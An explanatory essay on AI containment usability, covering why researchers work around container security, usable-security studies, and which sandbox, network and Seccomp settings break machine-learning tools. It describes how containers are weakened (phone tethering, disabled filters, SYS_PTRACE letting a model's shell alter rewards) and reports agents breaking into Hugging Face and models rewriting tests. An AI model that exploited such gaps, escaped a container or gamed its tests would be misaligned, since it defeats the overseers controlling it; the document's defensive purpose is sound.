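# Usability and AI containment: why researchers work around security limits, and how to test containers against research tools

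## What is AI containment, and how can poor usability defeat it?

AI containment means running an AI system behind technical and procedural barriers that limit what it can reach, change or communicate with while people build and test it. The contained environment is called a container. The researchers' training software, its libraries and the tools for inspecting results all run inside the same barriers as the model. If the barriers stop this software from working, researchers may avoid using the container or remove whichever barrier is in their way.

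Suppose a researcher is training a language model to repair faulty programs. The model writes a correction for each program, and the training software runs the corrected program through a set of tests and rewards the model when they pass, a method known as reinforcement learning. The model also has a shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer, so it can look through files, install libraries and try out a correction before submitting it. It will issue far more commands than anyone could read in advance. Nearly all will be harmless, but a few could rewrite the tests so that every correction passes, open a colleague's files, or contact a machine on the internet.

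*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) set out requirements for a container when containment was still a speculative subject. Its aim was to let researchers safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks, and trust the results. The container must block unintended channels in and out, keep log files out of the system's control, and halt a run when an automatic check, or tripwire, detects something wrong. It must also let researchers repeat a run exactly, return the hardware to a clean state and keep simultaneous experiments apart. Disconnecting the network therefore meets only some of the requirements. A disconnected program-repair model could still rewrite its own tests, and the researcher would then record a misleadingly high score.

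A year later, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) described containment as a tool for the testing period, not a long-term solution to AI safety. Leading laboratories now build such containers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-written code, isolation of riskier workloads from the internet, and fewer standing privileges. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, adds offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models.

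### The parts of a container

Most of these barriers apply the principle of *least privilege*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as restricting users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. The program-repair model needs access to the folder that holds the broken program, but it doesn't need to edit the tests, read the researcher's passwords or browse the internet.

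A sandbox applies the principle to untrusted code. NIST's *Sandbox* entry defines it as a restricted environment in which a program can use only authorised resources, which usually rules out the file system or the network. The researcher might run the model's shell in a sandbox and keep her own training software outside it, in another layer of the container.

Many sandboxes enforce such limits through system calls. A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, and each such request is a system call. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the basic interface between an application and the kernel. Some sandboxes filter these calls, allowing some and refusing the rest; the filter built into Linux is Seccomp. According to the documentation of gVisor, a sandbox from Google, someone has to fit the filter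 to each workload, and a secure filter can be impossible to write for a program that relies on very broad calls.

A software container, such as one made with Docker, packages a program with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on a researcher's laptop and on a cluster. NIST (2017) explains that the package doesn't include a kernel, so the program uses the host machine's. Because the program's system calls still go straight to that kernel, Google Cloud warns that traditional Linux software containers are not sandboxes. Putting a model in Docker therefore mostly just packages it, though the word "container" may lead a researcher to consider it contained.

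A virtual machine reproduces a complete computer, with its own kernel, inside another one, so a program that takes over the inner system must still get past the boundary around it. The gVisor documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but notes that each one boots a full kernel and reserves memory and processing power in advance. As a compromise, gVisor reimplements the Linux kernel's functions in an ordinary program, which handles the workload's system calls. The workload can't use any kernel feature that gVisor lacks, so a library may run on the researcher's laptop but fail in the sandbox.

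Training also needs graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The GPU driver, the software that passes work to them, needs low-level access to the hardware, which makes it harder to keep a model away from the hardware.

Outbound access is the ability of a workload to open connections to systems outside its environment. The researcher wants it mainly to install libraries, which a package mirror, an internal copy or relay of a public software repository, can supply instead. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* page distinguishes a true mirror, which is a whole or partial copy, from a proxy, which fetches whatever it does not hold from the public repository. This matters for containment because a proxy needs a live internet connection, whereas a true mirror can run on a network without one.

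### Secure but unusable, or usable up to a point

In the 2017 paper, Babcock and colleagues listed usability among the criteria for a successful container, along with soundness (independent experts can eventually become confident in its security) and breadth (it covers the many ways in which AGI might arise). They warned that a container could be secure but unusable in practice. They thought it would be worse if a container worked up to a point, after which a researcher would "break something security-critical to work around a limitation".

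They did not say why this is worse. One plausible reason is that a laboratory with a broken container still relies on it and may give the model more freedom as a result, while a laboratory that knows it has no container can be careful about what it runs.

Suppose the researcher's container works well for a month on one machine. Then the model outgrows that machine, so she spreads the training over eight, and the firewall blocks the traffic between them. She switches the firewall off. The firewall is a security-critical limit, because without it the model can reach things the container was meant to protect. If she had removed a cap on disk space instead, the disk would probably have filled up.

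Babcock and colleagues named two causes. One is incompatibility with the tools and libraries that AI researchers use, as with the firewall and the eight machines. The other is "overly obnoxious configuration", where everything would eventually work but needs so much setup that people give up or take shortcuts. They wanted container builders to work with AI researchers and test containers against the tools those researchers use.

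The paper offers no cases or measurements for any of this. Later work on Seccomp provides some evidence that configuration is a burden. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) found that developers write much more code to use Seccomp than to use other sandboxing mechanisms, with hundreds of lines in some packages, and that some developers copy their filters from other packages. A filter written for one program may block system calls that another program needs, or allow calls that it doesn't need.

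*Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a usability trial with seven developers who had all used Seccomp before, attributes part of the tool's difficulty to its power. Seccomp gives developers what amounts to a programming language, with a syntax close to machine code, and even people who have used it before can find it hard to apply correctly. Seven is a small sample, but if these developers struggle, a machine-learning researcher with a deadline is unlikely to do better.

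### Light, medium and heavy containment

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they burden the people developing the system. A light measure takes about as much effort as developing and using a software library. A medium one noticeably reduces performance or ease of development, and a heavy one severely hinders development or makes the system much less useful. Most of the examples below come from the 2017 paper.

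| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small | An off switch within reach; virtual machines; network firewalls; software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; independent live supervision, tested with drills; software that imitates the processor instruction by instruction; specialised hardware |
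| Heavy | Severe | Output limited to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; computation on data that stay encrypted throughout; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

A program-repair model that may only answer yes or no can't write a correction, so the researcher can no longer study what she set out to study. The 2017 paper also uses "heavy containment" to mean containment that people can confidently expect to hold a superintelligent system. Containment often fits both meanings, but a measure can severely restrict research and still be weak.

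In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) describe a current design that seems to belong in the middle row. It is for agents, AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a shell, and it routes all of an agent's network and storage traffic through a separate virtual machine. In their tests, file-system performance and the delay for small network messages each worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. They report a limited effect on typical agent tasks, which the program-repair exercises resemble. The training itself would presumably slow down more if it were spread over eight machines, because large amounts of data would move between them.

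A containment measure can slow researchers down even when it adds little computing overhead. Babcock and colleagues considered a mechanism that is reliable and adds no significant computation, but does not work with the development environment in which researchers would be most productive. They classed it as medium until somebody fixes the compatibility problems. For example, if a sandbox runs at full speed but a researcher's debugger crashes in it, she spends days hunting for errors by hand. Once the debugger works, the same sandbox becomes light, with no loss of security. Fixing compatibility problems can therefore make a measure acceptable to researchers.

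They thought that range was narrow. In 2016 they expected researchers to adopt at most light measures. According to the 2017 account, teams that knew they were dealing with potentially human-level AI would probably accept medium ones. Heavy measures were out of the question in a race because they would make a team fall behind its rivals.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 complicate this prediction. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI tightened its research environments, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. By late October it no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. So a company facing strong competition did accept a large expense, though only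 after an incident. But the measures were mainly sandboxes and network isolation, which the 2017 paper lists as light technologies. Much of the expense seems to have come from refitting workloads built for a more open network, which suggests that the paper underestimated what light technologies can cost a large organisation. OpenAI described nothing like the paper's heavy examples, so the prediction about those remains untested.

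### Four outcomes of an unusable container

Suppose the researcher's container allows no outbound access, so her training code tries to install a library, fails and stops. Four outcomes can follow, and they differ in how much protection is left and who knows about it.

If the failure comes on the first afternoon of a trial, the researcher may never adopt the container and may go back to running the model's shell on the laboratory's ordinary cluster. Going without a sandbox seems common, although the evidence is loose. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, "anecdotally", that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox, despite the many on offer. *Playing in the Sandbox* cites a count of only 802 packages that directly used sandboxing in their code, out of the tens of thousands available for the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora. Many of the other packages may have little need of a sandbox, so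 the count alone cannot show that difficulty put developers off. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* gives stronger evidence. It reports that Pledge and Unveil, two mechanisms that require less work from developers than Seccomp, are used at a higher rate even though they are recent.

Another researcher stays in the container but uses a workaround, an unapproved way to get the job done. She plugs in her phone as a modem to install a library, then forgets to unplug it. The model's commands can now travel over the same connection, while the security team's network diagram still shows the container as closed. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers working with air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks, may create unintended connections to get past technical problems.

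If she asks first, the security team may approve an exception that lets her workload reach a package mirror, which relays requests to the public repository. This leaves a record, and somebody can set an end date or watch the traffic. But the opening may technically be as wide as the one through her phone, because the relay is connected to the internet and a model that found a flaw in the relay could use that connection for unapproved purposes. A researcher who has waited three weeks for an answer may also give up and use her phone anyway.

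Finally, she may abandon the work. The container stays secure and nobody grants an exception, so she picks an experiment that needs no new libraries. The security logs will show no problem, but the laboratory won't learn what the original experiment would have taught it. If she had meant to find out whether the model cheats on its tests, the laboratory loses safety knowledge. Pausing work does similar but milder harm. In August 2026, a significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still waiting to meet its new security requirements, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

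## Why do competent people work around security rules?

The researcher who plugged in her phone to install a library knew that the container was supposed to be closed. Researchers in usable security, a field that studies how people cope with security measures, say that people bypass security mainly because it stops them from doing their jobs, and that many who do so understand and care about the risk. Security departments have often blamed such behaviour on ignorance or carelessness instead.

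Part of this idea dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing secure systems, including least privilege and *psychological acceptability*. Psychological acceptability means that a protection mechanism should be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly. It should also match the user's own idea of what she wants to protect, because she will make mistakes if she has to translate that idea into a very different language. The program-repair researcher wants a rule such as "the model may read the tests but not change them", but seccomp makes her think in terms of system calls.

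Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principle as design advice and did not study users. They were also mainly worried about mistakes, whereas the researcher with the phone chose to work around the rule.

### Passwords and working habits

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, asked users about choices like hers. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire on passwords, about half of them from employees of one technology company. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. Half the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

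Employees often blamed the security rules. One said that having to change his password every month forced him to write it down. Others chose easily guessed passwords or numbered them in a series (name1, name2, name3), which made them harder to remember correctly. Frequent changes are meant to limit the harm from a stolen password, but here they made passwords easier to steal.

Some rules didn't fit the way people worked. The technology company issued individual passwords to people who worked in groups and would have preferred shared ones. The construction firm had group passwords even for personal information such as email, and its staff firmly rejected them. Similarly, a container that gives every researcher a separate workspace may frustrate a team that debugs one training run together, even if the workspace is easy to use.

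Adams and Sasse also found that working around one security measure made people respect the others less. A researcher who has bypassed a pointless limit in her container may therefore be less careful with the firewall. Security staff who notice the workarounds tend to conclude that users are hopeless and impose stricter rules. Those rules take more effort to follow, which leads to more workarounds.

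All of this evidence is self-reported, and people who have broken a rule have a reason to blame it. The study also did not compare these users with similar people working under easier rules.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their answers depended on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, and on those they thought it had for the organisation. From these interviews, the researchers developed the idea of a *compliance budget*, a limited amount of effort that each person will put into security. They concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which their compliance declines.

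*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this work, lists what people weigh when deciding whether to follow a security rule. Following the rule can take physical and mental effort, cause delays and failures, and force people to start a task again. Working around it risks sanctions, as well as financial loss or a damaged reputation for the organisation. The burden users perceive matters more than the measured burden, and it builds up from one task to the next.

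Several container security measures that Babcock and colleagues would class as light could together impose a medium or heavy burden. A researcher who has already logged in twice, waited for a virtual machine to start and asked for access to a dataset may refuse one more small demand, even though a security team that tested that measure alone would find it easy to tolerate.

Seventeen interviews can show that some people reason this way, but not where the threshold lies or whether there is a sharp one.

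### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that internet users are often right to ignore security advice. He compared the cost of following a piece of advice with the harm that it prevents. If the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of falling victim to an attack by Δp, and an attack does harm H, the advice is worthwhile only if

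ΔCost < Δp · H.

If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Security advice that takes each user more than about one second a day to follow therefore uses more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

Herley applied the test to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. Spending one minute a day checking web addresses would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Users also had little money at stake, because banks generally refunded the losses. In Herley's view, security experts were wrong to treat users' time as if it had no value and to talk about the worst case when users cared about the average one.

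He worked from estimates and did not study employees. He acknowledged a serious lack of data on how often attacks succeed, said that most security advice has some benefit, and added a note that the paper should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies.

One part of Herley's argument fits containment well, because the researcher who makes the effort doesn't bear most of the loss. She loses a day waiting for her library, while an escape would mostly harm the laboratory or people outside it. But Herley's conclusion also depends on the average harm being small. He suggested it may be impossible to design worthwhile advice against very rare attacks. If H is large enough, a limit could be worth a day of a researcher's time even if Δp is tiny. Nobody has a good estimate of either number for a frontier model, so the inequality can't determine how strict a container should be.

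### Shadow security

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 staff in the United States and Britain at a large multinational company. The staff had volunteered after the company invited them through an email newsletter. They worked in areas such as network maintenance, IT, marketing and finance, at levels up to lower-middle management. In interviews of about 50 minutes each, they were asked about their experience of company policies but were not pressed to admit to breaking any.

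All 118 people knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Many still broke the rules when security got in their way.

| Problem | Interviewees who reported it | What one or more of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocked the task | 53 | Asked a sender to change a file's extension so that it would get through |
| The secure method was slower | 47 | Copied files to an unencrypted memory stick, then deleted them |
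| IT support was slow | 38 | Used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access |
| Too many passwords | 37 | Wrote them down |
| Systems didn't adapt to changed circumstances | 28 | Let a colleague into an email account during an absence |

One interviewee described a new colleague who waited about four months for access to the team's systems and used other people's logins in the meantime. By the time his own access was granted, he was about to leave.

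Kirlappos and colleagues use the term *shadow security* for the workarounds employees devise when they care about security but think they can't follow the official policy. These workarounds let them do their work and, they believe, still protect the company. The person with the memory stick, for example, deleted the files as a precaution, but deleted files are often recoverable, so anyone who found the stick might still have been able to read them.

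These practices can become part of a team's normal work. One interviewee learned the file-extension trick from other people and called it "the first trick that was taught to me". Fifty-seven interviewees said they made sense of security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Management may not hear about the workarounds, because employees who expect no answer have little reason to complain. Eight interviewees said the security concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed.

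The counts come from volunteers at one company, so they don't show how common each practice is elsewhere. People who care about security may have been more likely to volunteer, while others may have kept quiet about their worst violations. In *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (2013), Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse had already identified conflict with productive work as the key reason for non-compliance, based on 126 interviews and a survey of 1,256 employees. The two papers appear to share many interviews, so they don't count as separate confirmations. The survey is more useful because it reached about ten times as many people.

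Shadow security is especially risky in a container. An office worker's improvised precautions mostly need to stop outsiders who don't know about them. The researcher's phone connection, however, is on the same machine as a model with a shell, and the model can list the machine's network connections with a single command.

### Does expertise help?

In *Developers Are Not the Enemy!*, Green and Smith (2016) argued that people who write software, as machine-learning researchers do, have the same problem as office workers with too many passwords. They focused on cryptography libraries, which programmers often misuse, and wanted security specialists to make these easier to use correctly instead of blaming the programmers.

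*You Get Where You're Looking For* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory study in which 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, wrote security-related code under time pressure. Some could look for help only on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and others only in the official Android documentation. The Stack Overflow group wrote less secure code than the documentation group, but more of it worked, so a developer with a deadline had a good reason to prefer Stack Overflow.

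Search engines may make this worse. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure examples of cryptographic code from Stack Overflow appeared among Google's top results and attracted more clicks than secure ones.

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment in which 256 Python developers attempted common programming tasks, each using one of five cryptographic libraries. Simpler libraries prevented some bad choices, but developers still struggled when the documentation was poor or lacked examples. In about a fifth of the tasks where the code worked, the developer wrongly believed it was secure.

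These developers made mistakes, but as far as the experiments show, none of them knowingly broke an employer's rule. The results are good evidence that skilled people produce insecure work when the secure method is hard, and that they can fail to notice the problem. They provide little evidence of how often skilled people deliberately bypass a limit.

Among deliberate choices, the closest parallel to AI containment comes from an interviewee in the shadow-security study who needed to install software for technical work. He carried two company laptops, a locked one for everyday tasks and an unlocked one for everything else. Kirlappos and colleagues feared that people in his position would eventually do all their work on the laptop with wider access. A researcher with one contained machine and one ordinary machine would face the same temptation.

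Knowing about security doesn't guarantee sound judgement of risk either. In the doctoral thesis *Risk Perception and Attitude in Information Security Decision Making*, Mersinas found that security professionals dislike risk and ambiguity and are influenced by how a choice is worded. Expertise probably also makes workarounds easier. A machine-learning researcher could need only ten minutes to get past a firewall that a marketing assistant may have no idea how to bypass.

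### A worked decision

A workaround can benefit a team and harm its organisation. In a hypothetical case, three engineers need a package that the container blocks. Approval takes an eight-hour working day, and at $100 an hour each, waiting costs $2,400. They could install the package immediately through a phone.

If the security team catches them, they expect to lose bonuses and promotions worth $20,000 to them. The chance of being caught is 5%, so the expected penalty is $1,000. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the connection leads to a breach costing the organisation $50 million, an expected loss of $5,000.

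If the engineers bypass the block, they avoid a delay that costs them $2,400 but face an expected penalty of $1,000, so they gain $1,400 on average. The organisation avoids the same cost but takes on an expected loss of $5,000, so it loses $2,600 on average. If the security team cuts the wait to one hour, the delay costs only $300. The engineers would then have no incentive to bypass the block, because doing so would lose them $700 on average.

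More generally, let D be the cost of the delay, q the chance of detection, F the penalty, p the chance of a breach and L the loss from a breach. The team gains from a workaround when D > qF, and the organisation gains when D > pL. Here qF is $1,000 and pL is $5,000, so when a delay costs between those amounts, the team has an incentive to use a workaround that harms the organisation. If a delay costs more than $5,000, both would gain from a workaround, and the security team should probably consider an exception.

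Raising the penalty or the chance of detection can also remove the incentive. With a $20,000 penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 12%. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $48,000.

| Situation | Cost of delay | Expected penalty | Team's gain from bypassing | Organisation's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2,400 | $1,000 | $1,400 | −$2,600 |
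| Approval in one hour | $300 | $1,000 | −$700 | −$4,700 |
| Detection rises to 15% | $2,400 | $3,000 | −$600 | −$2,600 |
| Penalty rises to $60,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | −$600 | −$2,600 |
| Penalty doubles, but better hiding cuts detection to 2% | $2,400 | $800 | $1,600 | −$2,600 |
| Approval in one hour, but the team thinks detection is only 1% likely | $300 | $200 | $100 | −$4,700 |

Enforcement can also be too strong. If the chance of detection rose to 50%, the expected penalty would be $10,000. The team would then accept a delay costing $9,000 to spare the organisation an expected loss of $5,000.

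The last row of the table points to a weakness in the model, because people act on the odds they perceive rather than the actual odds. Most of the users in Adams and Sasse's study had never considered that anyone might track them. If the engineers are equally unaware, even an hour's wait gives them a reason to use the phone.

They may also care about the organisation, as most interviewees in the shadow-security study seemed to. If they counted its expected loss of $5,000 as their own, they would wait for approval. But if they put the chance of a breach at 1 in 50,000, the expected loss would seem to be only $1,000, and the workaround would still seem worth a net $400. They won't learn from experience that this estimate is too low. If 200 teams each used the workaround once a year, the organisation would have about a 2% chance each year of losing $50 million or more. In most years, nothing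 would go wrong for any of the teams, and they might decide that the rule was pointless.

A day's delay in an ordinary week costs some wages, but on the day before a conference deadline it may keep a researcher from submitting her paper in time. She might value making the deadline at far more than $2,400, while her employer would be content for her to submit the paper to the next conference.

Finally, people often work around rules out of habit, without weighing the decision. An engineer who has used her phone for months to avoid slow approvals may keep using it after approval becomes quick, much as people click through familiar warnings. A newcomer who learned the workaround from her may never have known there was a decision to make. Cutting the delay will therefore work better before the habit forms.

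### Would stricter enforcement work better?

A security manager could instead conclude from the example that the organisation should put holding people accountable for their actions ahead of convenience. On this view, any rule that protects something important will inconvenience somebody, and no redesign will cut the cost of every delay to $300.

The usable-security studies give some support to this. At the construction firm that Adams and Sasse studied, where security was weak and the threats were obvious, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords. In the shadow-security study, 20 interviewees said their colleagues' behaviour made them more careful, and one worked with somebody who turned unlocked screens upside down. Another 21 mentioned the effect of past security incidents. Nineteen credited measures that took little effort or came with some other change, such as shared desks on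 which nobody could leave papers overnight. Social pressure came up about as often as convenience in these interviews.

Liu, Wang and Camp (2009), in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, proposed combining accountability with some freedom by giving each employee a "risk budget" of points to spend on risky actions. Employees who finish their work with points left over earn a reward, and those who overspend are penalized. The paper reports that the scheme worked in experiments with human subjects. Employees can still take a risk to meet a deadline, but they have to do it openly.

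Formal monitoring worked less well at the technology company Adams and Sasse studied. The company required individual passwords partly so that it could trace each action to a person. Only one user had realised this, and he used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would get the blame, which left the audit trail pointing to the wrong people.

Kirlappos and colleagues argue that monitoring is expensive and that an organisation can't discipline everyone when a large share of employees break a rule. Threats it doesn't carry out deter nobody, and heavy-handed enforcement turns staff against the security department. In *The Criminalization of Compliance*, Haugh makes a related argument about corporate wrongdoing in general: employees find it easier to rationalise breaking the rules when companies model their compliance programmes on criminal law. His argument is legal and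 psychological, and he did not measure security behaviour.

This evidence is too weak to show that enforcement fails. Neither Adams and Sasse nor Kirlappos and colleagues varied the chance of detection or the size of the penalty, and the evasive user is a single case. An audit trail can't deter people who don't know about it, so the technology company had hardly tried holding people accountable. Monitoring may also be easier on a computing cluster than in an office, because software can record every new network connection. If a laboratory told its researchers about such monitoring and acted on what it found, the chance of detection could plausibly rise well above the 12% in the example.

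Harsh penalties also give people a reason to hide what they do. A researcher who fears for her job won't tell the security team that she used her phone, or that the container blocks a library half her colleagues need. The team then lacks the information it needs to fix the problem.

Another option is to enforce rules with technical controls, so that employees can't choose whether to comply. Kirlappos and colleagues concede that such "hard" controls may prevent shadow security, although they expect resentment to follow. *Designing for the Human Element in Security* lists longer-term effects of burdensome security, including employees who refuse company laptops, stop working with other organisations or leave. Technical controls also don't stop people who have the power to change them, and a researcher may administer her own machines.

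## Which containment measures stop machine-learning tools from working?

A researcher who administers her own machines often has reason to loosen their security settings, because training software uses parts of a computer that most programs don't. It opens connections between machines, compiles new code while it runs and lets one piece of hardware write directly into another's memory. Containers are partly meant to prevent these things. Most of the conflicts can be fixed narrowly, by granting the tool what it needs and little else, or broadly, by removing a whole layer of protection. The broad fix is often a single flag, while finding the narrow one takes some understanding of what went wrong.

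### Network isolation

The program-repair researcher's setup script installs libraries with pip, Python's package installer. It then downloads a pretrained model and a dataset from Hugging Face and sends its results to an experiment tracker, a web service that plots the progress of training runs. In a container without outbound access, all of these steps fail, some with misleading errors. When pip can't reach a repository, it retries and then reports that it found no matching version, as if she had misspelt the library's name.

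A firewall that discards traffic without replying makes the cause of a failure harder to spot, since the program just waits. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide to sandboxing AI coding agents on research clusters, gives the example of an agent whose attempt to send email through such a firewall times out after 30 seconds. This looks like a temporary fault worth retrying, so the guide's sandbox replaces the mail programs with a stub that prints the policy and exits at once.

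Opening the internet connection would let all of these tools work, but the model's shell could then use it too. Each need has a narrower solution. A package mirror can supply the libraries, although a mirror that relays requests can itself become a route out. The security team can download the model and dataset once and mount the copies read-only. Hugging Face's libraries have an offline setting that stops them from checking the site for newer versions. Weights & Biases, a popular tracker, can record to a local folder for someone to upload later. That upload still takes data out of the container, so a laboratory worried about what a model might hide in its logs could run a tracker inside the container instead.

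Some experiments need the live web, for example when an agent has to read documentation. *Admin Hardening Options* compares three ways to control this access: firewall rules for a separate user account that runs the agent, firewall rules for a marked group of processes, and a sandbox with no network interface, whose traffic must go through a proxy. The proxy can log every connection, but it breaks any program that ignores proxy settings. A researcher would see pip succeed while another tool on the same machine reports no network, and might well conclude that the proxy is faulty.

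All three designs allow ordinary web traffic and block a few dangerous destinations, such as remote logins and the laboratory's internal addresses. That suits a coding assistant that might reach one of these destinations by mistake. It wouldn't stop a capable model from deliberately sending data out, because any permitted encrypted connection could carry the data, as the guide's author concedes. The author also notes that no security professional has formally reviewed the guide.

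### System-call filters, debuggers and profilers

Docker applies a Seccomp filter to every software container unless the user overrides it. According to Docker, the filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls and is compatible with most applications. A program that makes a blocked call gets a "permission denied" error, much as it would if it tried to open another user's file.

The researcher is most likely to hit the filter when she investigates a problem. A profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, relies on the system call `perf_event_open`. A debugger attaches to a running process and reads its memory. Docker restricts both that system call and debugger access because they could leak information about the host machine.

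A common suggestion is to switch the filter off and grant the software container SYS_ADMIN, one of the broadest of the *capabilities* into which Linux divides an administrator's powers. *Container-native multi-node NCCL on 2x DGX Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that much less is needed. CAP_PERFMON was enough to profile the processor with NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, and SYS_PTRACE was enough to attach a debugger. The test covered one recent kernel on one kind of machine, so a laboratory would have to repeat it on its own machines.

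Switching off the filter also removes protections unrelated to profiling. Docker blocks io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, because attackers can use its flaws to break out of a software container. It also blocks a type of socket that a program could use to gain higher privileges by exploiting a vulnerability catalogued in 2026. A researcher who disabled the filter to find a slow line of code would expose the host to both attacks. She could instead supply a custom profile that allows only the extra call she needs.

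If the training software and the model's shell share a software container, the SYS_PTRACE permission could let the model's commands attach to the training process and change the rewards in its memory. Running the shell in a separate sandbox and granting the permission only to the training software avoids this.

Kubernetes, which runs software containers across a cluster, doesn't apply a filter by default, so the filter can be missing even though nobody removed it. The documentation for version 1.34 describes a setting that makes Kubernetes use the filter supplied with the underlying software. Without that setting, a job can run on the cluster but fail on a workstation with Docker, and the security team may wrongly believe the filter is in place.

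Changing permissions won't fix some profiling problems. NVIDIA lists as a known issue that its profilers can't gather hardware measurements on a vGPU, which is one virtual machine's share of a GPU. The researcher can't fix this from inside her virtual machine. She needs a session on a whole GPU, preferably on a machine with no sensitive data.

### Read-only files, new code and shared memory

A read-only file system stops a model from rewriting its tests or leaving files for its next run. It also stops just-in-time compilers, which translate code into machine instructions while a program runs. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relies on one called Triton to produce fast code for GPUs. Triton saves what it compiles in the user's home directory and builds a small C library, which it loads into the running program.

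If the home directory is read-only, Triton stops with a clear error. If the directory is writable but the system blocks new code from running there, the message may be "failed to map segment from shared object", which few researchers would connect with a security setting. A researcher could turn compilation off and accept slower training, or make the whole file system writable and executable. A smaller change is to point Triton's cache at one scratch directory, allow code to run from there, and erase the directory after each run. The model's shell must not have access to this directory, or the model could replace a compiled file with its own and the training software would load it.

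Banning new executable files is a weak barrier against a model that can use Python, because the model can write a script and run it with the existing Python interpreter. The exception for Triton therefore weakens containment only slightly, provided that only the training software can access the scratch directory.

Limits on shared memory cause a different failure. To keep a GPU busy, PyTorch starts several worker processes that load and prepare the next batches of data. When a worker passes a tensor, or array of numbers, to another process through a queue, PyTorch moves it into shared memory, which both processes can read. Docker allows a software container only 64 megabytes of shared memory by default, and NVIDIA warns that this may not be enough for these data loaders.

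When shared memory runs out, the worker crashes with a "bus error", which sounds like a hardware fault. In *Shm error in docker*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, the first reply suggests the flag `--ipc=host`. This makes the software container use the host's shared memory, where it may be able to read or alter other workloads' data. The flag `--shm-size` instead enlarges the container's private shared memory, which uses some memory but doesn't give the container access to anything else.

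Another user, in *Docker with no ipc=host but multiple workers*, couldn't set either flag because the administrator did not want to change settings that other people's software relied on. The advice was to use fewer workers, or just one, which may leave the GPU idle while it waits for data. The cap protected very little, but for this user it was as hard to change as a security-critical limit. A researcher in that position has good reason to look for a machine with no administrator.

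### How compatible is a replacement kernel?

gVisor's substitute for the Linux kernel could in principle fail on any program that relies on some detail of the original. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, measured how often it does. Tencent trains agents to fix bugs in real software, much as the program-repair researcher does, and runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. The engineers ran 74,379 test cases twice, once in gVisor and once in an ordinary software container that used the host's kernel.

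| Environment | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software container | 86.78% |
| gVisor before fixes | 85.18% |
| gVisor after fixes | 86.91% |

The fixes raised the pass rate by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 1,300 cases. Most of the gain came from a handful of projects, so one fix could make hundreds of cases pass. Some failures came from features gVisor lacked, including `copy_file_range`, a system call for copying data between files, and several of the small virtual files in which Linux publishes its settings. One subtler cause was an error in how gVisor reported closed connections, which made tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. A researcher would have seen a slow cluster and probably blamed the sandbox's general overhead.

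Many of the failures had causes other than gVisor. A build of the email program Thunderbird often failed in gVisor because one step deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The same build also failed in five of seven runs without gVisor, so anyone who tested only in the sandbox would have mistaken the bug for an incompatibility. The sandbox's slower system calls only made the bug more likely to show, and running the two steps one after the other fixed it.

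Tan and colleagues conclude that the two environments perform about equally, which is fair for the total but not for every project. In one collection of 1,632 cases, gVisor passed more cases than the ordinary software container even before the fixes. A sandbox can't repair faulty code, so chance or differences in setup must account for part of that gap, and similar gains could offset real failures elsewhere in the total. In another collection, of 7,046 cases, gVisor still trailed by 0.9 percentage points, or about 65 cases, after the fixes.

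Such failures would waste the researcher's time and also distort the model's training. If the sandbox makes a correct repair fail its tests, the training software withholds the reward, and the model is trained as if the repair were wrong.

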